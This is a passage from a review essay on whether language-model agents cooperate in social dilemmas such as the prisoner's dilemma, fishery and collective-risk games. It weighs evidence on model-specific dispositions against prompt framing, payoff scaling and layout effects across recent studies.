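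The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt, which originally called the pool a "climate account" and told the group that it must reach the target. Payments did not change under a neutral wording, which is better evidence for a built-in default than anything in Affonso's study. But telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced most of the payments when the risk was zero.

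It is less certain what the default consists of. The models may have been doing simple arithmetic, since 120 units divided among six players over ten rounds is exactly 2 per player per round, one of the three permitted amounts, and the original prompt hints twice at an equal split. Four models from different developers also behaved in nearly the same way, so the experiment is better evidence for a habit that models share than for a disposition particular to each.

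### Tournaments and a game of reputation

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for such dispositions in earlier experiments, reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma alongside ten classic strategies. After each phase, high-scoring players gained copies and low-scoring players lost them. The models are old and small by current standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

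When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 95.7%. Another round was too unlikely to make cooperation worthwhile, so Gemini did better by defecting, and its copies replaced GPT-4o Mini in the population. But matches averaged little more than one round, so GPT-4o Mini's rate mainly reflects its first move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call each model's pattern of replies a "strategic fingerprint", and the patterns do differ between models. In a tournament with Claude 3 Haiku, all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time, but after being exploited Claude cooperated again in 63% of cases, GPT-4o Mini in 47% and Gemini in 9%. GPT-4o Mini's pattern was less stable than the word "fingerprint" suggests, however. In an earlier tournament, where matches had the same chance of ending but most opponents were scripted, it cooperated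 again in only 16% of such cases.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor benefits only if other agents learn of the donation and reward it. After twelve rounds, the half of the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. After ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

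That ranking leaves out large differences between runs of the same model. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model only five times, and cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three. If the researchers are right that there is a threshold, a small difference in the opening strategies can determine whether a group prospers, and one run reveals little about the model.

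A different method, from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), has models write a complete strategy in advance. That paper compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the method with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. The three kinds of strategy then competed in a simulated population of twelve until one had taken over the whole population.

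From an even start, Claude Sonnet 4.6's populations ended up aggressive in 2% of runs, cooperative in 49% and neutral in 49%. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been 4%, 49% and 47%. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that Anthropic's models keep their disposition from one generation to the next, and says the results correlate most strongly with the developer.

There are two reasons to doubt this view. First, the outcome depends on how well a model writes aggressive strategies when told to, which is more a skill than an inclination. GPT-5.4 Mini comes out as the most cooperative model partly because its aggressive strategies were so poor, earning less than half as much as its cooperative ones under the standard prompt. Second, its neutral strategies, arguably the closest thing here to a default, cooperated with each other 88% of the time, while those of the other three models did so at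 or very near 100% of the time.

The results also depend on the prompt. With the standard wording, populations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini each turned aggressive in 2% of runs. When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, the figure rose to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for Claude and 12% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When the models revised their own strategies, Claude's figure (23%) was slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's (21%).

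Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended the method to larger groups and also found substantial differences between models. They asked the models for one set of strategies that served the group and another that served the individual. The two sets differed least for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in all three games, so models evidently differ in how far they follow an instruction about whose interests to serve.

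### Developers and versions

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but this mostly reflects a difference between Anthropic's models and the rest. In a simple calculation from the published rates, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variation among the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but about 2% when Anthropic's six models are excluded. Affonso found a similar pattern in the models' written reasoning, where Anthropic's models used distinctive vocabulary and the grouping by developer disappeared without them.

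Anthropic's models still lead in a fairer comparison. Its four larger models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time, while the five frontier models from Google and OpenAI cooperated 23 to 56% of the time with the same scripted partners. The frontier models played only 56 to 90 cooperation games each, compared with up to 616 for the cheaper ones, so their rates are uncertain by roughly plus or minus 6 to 10 points. This is precise enough to distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.3 but not to rank the four Claude models.

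Successive versions from one developer can differ as much as models from different developers. The table lists Affonso's cooperation rates by product line, older versions first.

| Product line | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
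| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4.5 70.4%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano and leaves out the larger models. Cooperation did fall steeply among the Mini models alone, but the larger GPT-5.4 is nearly back to the level of GPT-4.1. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the study's own figures, it would defect less than twice as often, in 94% of decisions rather than about 50%. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

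Cooperation changes by 20 points or more between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so it is a trait of particular versions rather than of developers. It could still be a real disposition of each version, which would matter to anyone who upgrades. Affonso suspects that Anthropic's practice of training models on a written set of principles plays a role, but none of these studies compares one model before and after such training, so they don't establish whether the training causes the disposition.

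### One model, two characters

Affonso's rates come from a single prompt template, so they can't show whether a model would keep the same disposition under another. Han and colleagues found that even the language of the prompt changes how much a model cooperates. But a few models appear in more than one study, which allows a rough check.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in two studies, which counts against the view that a model carries a cooperative disposition from its training. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated. In the games run by Pal and colleagues, it cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, and it was one of the four models that never defected in the ten-round games. Both studies labeled the choices with neutral letters, and both included the same standard payoffs.

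The two studies used different procedures. Affonso pooled ten games, set the models to answer with more randomness, and let them write out their reasoning, while Pal and colleagues required a single letter with no explanation. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter that meant "cooperate" could change from one round to the next. A model that just repeated its partner's last letter would then seem not to reciprocate at all. Whatever the cause, neither study alone can establish how cooperative Llama 3.3 70B is.

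GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this view somewhat better, because GPT-4o Mini was the more cooperative and more forgiving of the two in two studies. In the tournament where Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each round a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 88% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85%. In Affonso's games the rates were only 50% and 29%, a difference one might expect with different opponents and rules.

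## The view that cooperation follows the wording

Llama 3.3 70B's two contradictory records would be unsurprising if a language model had no cooperative tendencies of its own and acted as its prompt suggested. On this view, the model's conduct fits the setting described, whether that is a business or a story about friends, largely regardless of the payoffs. The view has a theoretical basis, and some of the largest effects in this research seem to support it.

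### Continuing a text in character

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its training documents come from many writers who disagree with each other, so it can predict a document better if it infers what kind of person is writing. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes do this, forming rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs and goals that then shape the models' output.

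Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles, and 64% of the articles it then wrote were consistent with one of the two coherent kinds of author. A simple classifier identified the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one kind, the network wrote like that kind of author 89% of the time. The network as a whole believed neither set of statements, and Andreas says the same of real models trained on text by people who disagree: beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context".

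Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe chatbots in much the same way in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Hidden text at the start of a conversation describes a character, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. The model doesn't settle on one character in advance, which they illustrate with the game of twenty questions. A model asked to think of an object doesn't choose one. If the player gives up and regenerates the model's final answer several times, it may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier replies. They argue that there is no true self behind the characters.

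Neither paper is about social dilemmas, but their ideas apply to them easily. A prompt about two chief executives resembles many texts in which executives pursue profit, so a competitive move is a likely continuation. In a repeated game, the record of earlier rounds also becomes part of the text the model continues, and each round narrows down the sort of character who would have played that way.

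Shanahan and colleagues were writing about the base model, before a company trains it to be a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to finished products. They propose that this later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. They are unsure how complete this explanation is. If it is right, a prompt can affect play either by giving the model another role, such as a chief executive, or by changing the situation that the Assistant faces. Dispositions like those Affonso describes would also fit the account, as traits of the Assistant. So the theory alone is not enough to settle whether cooperation depends on the wording or on the model.

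### Information, instructions and form

The experiments change prompts in ways that differ a good deal in what they can prove.

- Some changes give the agent information about norms or partners, for example that its partner is a friend or sometimes makes mistakes. A sensible agent may treat a friend and a rival differently even for the same points, as people do.
- Other changes instruct the agent, as a persona instruction does, for example by setting the goal of maximizing profit.
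- Changes of form, such as new letters for the actions or a different order of options, do neither.

A change in wording is plainly a surface cue only if the meaning stays the same. To show that the wording itself governs cooperation, an experiment needs to change the wording without changing the meaning, or to show that agents react far more strongly than the change in meaning warrants.

### Friends and chief executives

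*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) reports the best-known early framing experiment. The experiment combined four games with five settings, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all now long out of date, played each combination 300 times, one round at a time.

The games use the same payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2 points in different arrangements. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game called Snowdrift, a player gets 10 points by defecting against a cooperator. In Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight, both players get 10 points if both cooperate. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The settings are a summit between two nations, a meeting of chief executives, a negotiation over environmental rules, a talk between teammates competing for promotion, and a chat between friends.

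In most settings, GPT-4 cooperated in Stag Hunt and the Delight and defected in the other two games. When playing with a friend, it almost always cooperated in all four games. GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the Delight.

Lorè and Heydari then measured how much each game and each setting helped to predict a model's choices. Adding up their figures lets us compare the two influences on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction.

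| Model | Contribution of the game | Contribution of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

GPT-3.5 has been described as highly sensitive to context. The setting mattered more than the game for that model, but neither mattered much, because it defected most of the time. GPT-4 is a better example of a framing effect, and about two-thirds of the setting's contribution for that model came from the chat between friends.

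The prompts, which appear in full in an earlier version, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), set a different goal in each setting. The chief executive's goal is the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's is whatever will be "most beneficial for your friendship" and fit the agent's own values. The environmental negotiation, where the goal includes the company's public image, also made GPT-4 more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 may therefore have done what each prompt asked, though a second part of the prompt always asked for the highest possible score.

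GPT-4's explanation for cooperating with a friend fits the role-play account fairly well. The prompt said the decision was a one-time event, which in game theory is a reason to defect. GPT-4 treated it as a reason to cooperate, because there would be no later chance to make amends, as someone in a story about friendship might think. But Lorè and Heydari warn that such explanations may not match what produced the choice.

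### Putting the payoffs into the story

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models on 1,535 short stories about risks from AI. In one story, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story describes each outcome in words and makes clear which are better and worse, so the choice is a prisoner's dilemma. In each game, the model plays one round against a copy of itself.

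In the 490 prisoner's dilemma stories, the models cooperated 47% of the time on average. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. But this also removed the weapons, patients and elections that put outsiders at stake, so an agent that cares about harm to outsiders has good reason to act differently in the two versions.

Cobben and colleagues tested a milder, more informative change, keeping the stories and adding the payoffs as numbers. Across 14 models playing the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken (also called Snowdrift), the share of equilibrium play, in which neither player could gain by switching alone, rose by 7.7 percentage points. The share of choices that gave the two players the highest combined payoff fell by 10.6 points. Repeated runs of the benchmark typically varied by less than 2 points overall, so these changes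 are unlikely to be noise.

The stories already ranked the outcomes, so adding numbers didn't change which choice was selfish. The numbers did add the size of each gain and loss, and a model might reasonably treat them as a sign that points are what counts. Adding them was therefore partly a change in information and partly a change in form, which makes it better evidence for the wording view than removing the story.

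Cobben and colleagues suggest that numbers in the prompt lead models to reason in a more self-interested way. In the written reasoning of four models, they found more mentions of maximizing payoffs when the models made socially worse choices. But they grouped the reasoning by the choice it led to, not by whether the prompt contained numbers, so this doesn't show that the numbers changed how the models reasoned.

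How much the wording matters also depends partly on the model, and the average hides large differences. Once they saw the numbers, the GPT-5 models and three others made the socially best choice 15 to 30 points less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast made it more often.

GPT-5 Nano is perhaps the most striking case for the wording view. It cooperated in 49% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, but in only 1.5% of its decisions in Affonso's neutrally worded games. Based on the rules alone, we would expect the opposite, because the stories were single-round and Affonso's games were repeated, and repetition gives a selfish player more reason to cooperate. Its almost total defection seems to reflect how it plays abstract games, and is weak evidence of what it would do as a defence minister.

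Emphasis can also increase cooperation. When *SODE* (2026) added a prompt that stressed the long run, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, cooperated more steadily with a generous partner. A model with ordinary instruction training hardly changed. If the wording simply prompted the models to play a character, one might have expected both to respond. The reasoning model may have made better use of a relevant reminder.

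### One vote, two descriptions

Wang and Zhang (2026) report the largest effect in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They gave 82 models two descriptions of a life-or-death vote. In the first, every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, but everyone survives if more than half choose B.

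Each model answered each version twenty times, with no other instructions. Models chose B in 4.3% of responses under the first description and 68.8% under the second. The table shows B's share of valid answers for some of the eleven model families.

| Family | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 0% | 85% |
| GPT | 9% | 78% |
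| Qwen | 5% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 35% |

Claude models never chose B under the first description or A under the second, although about a quarter of their responses to each were invalid. DeepSeek's models chose B more often than any other family under the first description and less often than any other under the second. The sample includes only three DeepSeek models, but one would expect such a reversal if families had no stable order of cooperativeness.

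This isn't a social dilemma, however, because whoever chooses A always survives, and if everyone chooses A, nobody dies. Choosing B is risky and can save only others who chose B. It could be generous or merely reckless, so Wang and Zhang's description of it as pro-social is debatable.

The two descriptions also differ in content. Only the first includes an explicit guarantee that A is safe, and only the second mentions that everyone can survive. A careful reader could work out both facts from either version, except that the second doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. Still, a shared description can help voters predict each other. If everyone reads in the second description that a majority for B saves everyone, more people will probably choose B, which makes B less dangerous.

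Wang and Zhang propose that framing matters more when agents can't communicate, but they didn't test any agents that could. They show that a change of emphasis can reverse the choices of many models at once. The facts hardly differ between the framings, so it seems unlikely that they would justify a swing of 64 points. Of all the framing experiments here, this one comes closest to showing a reaction out of proportion to what the words convey.

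### Friends and enemies at the lake

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested framing in the GovSim fishery by adding a few lines to each agent's prompt about how the fishermen related to each other. The lines described the agents' attitudes, their trust in each other or their influence on each other, with a score of 1 for the most positive relation and −1 for the most negative. The rules of the fishery stayed the same.

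The researchers scored each group out of 100, combining survival, overuse, total catch and equality. With three GPT-4.1 agents, the score was 81 to 82 points higher when all relations were positive than when all were negative, whether the lines were about attitude, trust or influence. With Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 37 to 38 points. With Qwen-3-32B, it was 50 points for trust, but five runs per condition were too few to tell whether positive relations raised or lowered the score for attitude and influence.

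These effects are very large, given that the fish breed at the same rate however the agents feel about each other. But the added lines define −1 as "hostility and resentment", and the prompt for attitudes ends by stating that the agent makes all its decisions considering these attitudes. A hostile GPT-4.1 agent that empties the lake is therefore acting as its prompt describes. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 already managed the lake without any added lines, and making all relations positive barely changed its score.

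Shen and colleagues also tried lines stating that every relation was neutral, and the result is more puzzling. These lines ought to make little difference, but in groups of three they lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with the original prompt. The comparisons aren't independent, since each model's three results share one baseline, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Perhaps the agents took "neutral" to mean less goodwill than they would otherwise have assumed. Merely mentioning hostility and resentment as options may also have made them less cooperative, in which case they were responding to something much closer to a surface cue.

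### When only the form changes

In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 played ten rounds against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. The researchers then changed the order of the options, the letters for the actions, and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. The rate of joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. Two cover stories, explicit goals and longer games didn't get GPT-4 to forgive the defection either.

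When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again, as people do in similar experiments. It responded to a relevant fact but not to changes of form, which is roughly how a sensible agent would behave. However, it didn't adjust when the chance of the game continuing changed, though that should also have mattered.

Less capable models did much worse. Akata and colleagues left several out of their main experiments, including Falcon and the smaller versions of Llama 2, because these models chose whichever option was listed first more than 95% of the time. Bin Tareaf's 58-point drop after a swap of two options shows that the layout of the prompt can also affect models newer than those of 2023.

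In GT-HarmBench, randomizing the order of options reduced success by 10.5 points on average in games where both players must pick the same option. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points. Relying on the order isn't clearly a mistake, because choosing the first option is a reasonable way to match a partner who sees the same list.

A change of language is another borderline case. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had three older models play a public goods game in English and in Vietnamese. Cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese, especially in the early rounds. The rules were the same, so the language looks like a surface cue, but a Vietnamese prompt may also suggest Vietnamese players with different customs. On the role-play account, the model would continue the text as such players might.

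Shen and colleagues provide a rare comparison of meaning and form within one experiment, though it uses a debate rather than a social dilemma. Three models discussed 100 exam questions under either positive or negative "influence" labels. They then repeated the discussions with paraphrased labels and with the original labels reordered. The table shows how often models that disagreed at first ended in agreement.

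| Version of the labels | All negative | All positive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.0% | 73.9% |
| Paraphrased | 30.8% | 70.4% |
| Reordered | 33.3% | 76.6% |

The models responded mainly to what the labels meant. Changing the meaning from negative to positive raised agreement by 32 to 43 points. Changing only the form moved it by at most 11 points, and some of that is probably chance because there were so few questions.

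Most of the evidence for the wording view, including the largest effects, comes from prompts that describe a friend, assign a goal, remove the victims or announce hostility. A model with a stable disposition could respond to all of these. The results show that whoever writes the prompt has a great deal of control over cooperation, which matters to anyone who deploys such agents, but they don't show that the models react to words regardless of their meaning. The evidence for that is more limited and comes mostly from option order and a few near-equivalent descriptions, so stricter tests, such as the rescaled payoffs of Han and colleagues, are more informative.

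The text also cannot fully explain cooperation, because different models respond very differently to the same text. In the prisoner's dilemma stories in GT-HarmBench, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. If both were continuing the story in character, their training had led them to predict very different behaviour from a defence minister.

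## Whether models play the same game the same way when it is described differently

Even if models respond differently to the same prompt, they may not have stable dispositions, because each might behave differently under another prompt. Two studies from 2026 test for stability more cleanly than most framing experiments can. They change the size of the numbers in the payoff table and the layout of a few lines of text, which give a model no new reason to act.

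### A prisoner's dilemma in ten sizes

Han and colleagues used a version of the game about a criminal interrogation. Each agent chooses Option A (defection) or Option B (cooperation) in each of ten rounds, knows there will be ten, and aims to keep its total penalty low. The researchers made ten versions by multiplying all the penalties by different factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The table shows three of them.

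| Outcome | Factor 0.01 | Factor 1 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 0.02 each | 2 each | 2,000 each |
| Both choose A | 0.06 each | 6 each | 6,000 each |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 for A, 0.1 for B | 0 for A, 10 for B | 0 for A, 10,000 for B |

Take the version with a factor of 1. If the other agent chooses B, an agent that chooses A gets a penalty of 0 instead of 2, which saves 2. If the other agent chooses A, it gets 6 instead of 10, which saves 4. An agent that expects its partner to choose B with probability *q* therefore saves, on average,

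2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 2*q*

by defecting in that round. This is positive for any *q*, and a change of scale makes the saving larger or smaller but never removes it. Mutual cooperation also still costs each agent a third of what mutual defection costs. Whatever an agent believes about its partner, the penalties give it no reason to play differently at another scale.

The researchers tested Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each against a copy of itself. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and each prompt included one line that called the agent either cooperative or selfish. They repeated every combination of personas ten times, for a total of 10,000 pairings and 200,000 decisions.

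The table gives cooperation rates in per cent at seven of the ten scales. The last column is the gap in percentage points between a model's highest and lowest rates across all ten.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
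| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

All five models varied more than chance would explain, but some only slightly. The highest and lowest of ten averages will differ by chance even if the description of the game has no effect. Judging from the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap of around 5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, so its actual gap of 8 points indicates a small effect.

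Grok 4.20's 64 points are different, because the model seems to have responded to particular numbers more than to the size of the stakes. Taking the game more seriously as the penalties grow wouldn't explain why its cooperation dropped to 63% at a factor of 0.5, between rates of about 81% on either side, and to 65% at a factor of 100, between rates of about 87%. Both dips appear in all five languages, so they are probably not noise. At a factor of 0.5 the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5, the figures in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, which may have prompted a memorized answer, but that wouldn't explain the dip at 100.

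The effect also appears on the first move, before the agents can react to each other. Grok's first-move cooperation rate varied by 76 points across the scales, and Gemini's by 37.

People respond to the stakes in experiments with real money, but Han and colleagues note that these effects are usually modest and tend to go in the same direction within a game. Here the models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change happened at penalties of 10 or less, where no person would see much at stake.

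Huynh and colleagues tested four of the same five models in a collective-risk game, and most of the four hardly changed their payments as the risk of catastrophe rose. A sensible agent would instead respond to the risk and ignore the units.

### The same change of scale in five languages

The effect of scale depends on the language of the prompt. In English, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rose from 45% at a factor of 0.01 to 86% at a factor of 1. In French, the same change lowered it from 75% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation also rose in English, from 35% to 44%, and fell in French, from 65% to 37%. Each figure comes from only 40 pairings, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain shifts as large as GPT-5.4 Nano's.

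Language also changed the overall level of cooperation. Averaged over the ten payoff scales, switching from English to Vietnamese lowered Claude's cooperation rate by about 18 points and GPT's by about 23, raised Grok's by about 10, and left Qwen's almost unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by much of the same team, tested three payoff scales in English and Vietnamese with older models.

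The Chinese and Arabic results are harder to interpret because those prompts contain a mistake. They list penalties, as the other prompts do, but then set the goal of maximizing a reward. Han and colleagues took the prompts from an existing toolkit and deliberately kept its flaws so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. The mistake is the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain why cooperation varies with scale within Chinese or Arabic. But a gap between Chinese and English may come from the mistake rather than the languages, so the comparisons above use only English, French and Vietnamese.

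### Selfish agents that cooperate more

The persona line produced the oddest result. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model cooperated when described in the prompt as cooperative than when described as selfish. A negative number means the "selfish" agents cooperated more.

| Model | All penalties 1 or less | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
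| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when they were supposed to be selfish. The effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the largest penalty rose from 1 to 2.5, but it never reversed for Qwen or Grok. Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 80% of the time as a selfish agent and 7% of the time as a cooperative one.

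Han and colleagues suggest that the story causes the difference, at least for Qwen and Grok. In an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who cooperates with the police by betraying the other suspect.

Another possibility is that the models misread the penalties as rewards. If the numbers were rewards, Option B would score higher than Option A whatever the other agent did (10 against 6, or 2 against 0). A selfish agent should then choose Option B, which the researchers would count as cooperation. This mistake is easy to make. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, which used the same numbers, describes 10 as the temptation to defect and 6 as the reward for cooperating, but contradicts this by calling Option A defection, when under that reading it would be cooperation.

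Either misunderstanding would explain why Qwen's results are reversed, and would mean that the "cooperation rate" partly measures defection. Neither fully explains the results for Claude and Gemini, which followed the persona normally at larger scales and would have had to misread only the smallest numbers. Han and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the agents' choices, but they didn't test whether the models understood the game. Asking each model to pick its preferred outcome at every scale would help a good deal in testing this. The prompt is at least possible to follow, since a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated far more under the cooperative persona at every scale. The researchers report that model separately because its developer offered it only as a preview.

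The misreading alone doesn't explain the models' inconsistency. If the numbers are rewards, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma with the options swapped, and multiplying the rewards still makes no strategic difference. An agent that misread the game the same way each time would play the same way each time. But the misreading makes the inconsistency harder to interpret, because Grok's rise from 27% to 91% could be a change from selfish to cooperative play or a change in how it read the table.

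The researchers offer several other explanations, such as rewards below 1 being rare in the models' training text. They tested one narrow version of this idea by writing Gemini's penalties with three decimal places instead of two. This changed its cooperation by about 1 point, whereas changing the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10 points. The number of decimal places is therefore not the cause, at least for Gemini.

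### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested an even more trivial change by writing one persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a small table. In all three versions, the agent should maximize its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's play, and adjust its strategy to gain an advantage.

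The game was the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt named the two actions Cooperate and Defect. In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt described the game in a paragraph, 23.0% when it used bullet points and 97.0% when it used a table.

High cooperation is consistent with the persona. Two agents that cooperate throughout earn 30 points each, while two that defect throughout earn 10, so cooperating with a copy is a good way to maximize a long-term payoff. Strangely, though, GPT-5.2 did this under two of the layouts and mostly did not under the third.

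The table below gives the change in self-play cooperation, in percentage points, when the paragraph became a list or a table. The last column shows the largest difference among three descriptions of the game: one in standard game-theory terms, one about fairness and exploitation, and one about risk.

| Model | Paragraph to bullets | Paragraph to table | Largest effect of the game's description |
|---|---|---|---|
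| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 |

GPT-5.2's drop in cooperation between the paragraph and the bullet points must be due to the layout, or possibly to the bullets' lack of row labels. The table repeats the bullet points word for word, adding only short labels such as "Goal" and "Style", and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost fully with it. The same explanation holds for most of Claude Haiku 4.5's drop. Comparing only the paragraph and the bullets would not have ruled out wording as the cause, because the paragraph begins "You are a strategic participant", for instance, while the bullets are four bare commands.

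Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation fell equally when the game was described in bullets and in a table. Both versions use the same wording and neither is prose, so we can't tell whether the wording or the format caused the drop.

The layout of the persona mattered far more than the description of the game for every model except DeepSeek. The description should matter more, since only it gives an agent a reason to play differently. GPT-5.2 cooperated 19 points more when the prompt described defection as exploitation than with the standard description.

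Because cooperation can't exceed 100%, that 19-point rise means GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 81% of the time with the standard description. Yet it cooperated 98% of the time in the persona experiment, with the same paragraph and the same game. The two prompts present the game slightly differently. For example, one asks for a "reasonable action", while the other sets the goal of maximizing total points. A researcher might treat either prompt as a neutral baseline, but the cooperation rates they produce differ by at least 17 points.

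Ye and colleagues tested only one persona, which mentions exploiting the opponent, and models given no persona might be steadier. They also ran each condition only 30 times. Their program counted unreadable replies as defections, so a layout that led to more garbled replies would also lower the cooperation rate, though hardly by 75 points.

### How two copies enlarge a small shift

In self-play, a change of layout affects both players, and each then reacts to the other. Suppose neither player ever forgives a defection, and each cooperates in the first round with probability *p*. Cooperation lasts only if both cooperate in the first round, which happens with probability *p*². If *p* is 0.9 under one layout and 0.6 under another, cooperation lasts in 81% of games under the first and 36% under the second. The layouts then differ by 30 points in how often each player starts by cooperating, but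 by 45 points in how often cooperation lasts.

For any two opening probabilities *p* and *r*, the difference in results is

*p*² − *r*² = (*p* − *r*)(*p* + *r*).

Self-play therefore enlarges a difference when the two probabilities add up to more than 1 and shrinks it when they add up to less. With opening probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the same 30-point difference shrinks to 15 points.

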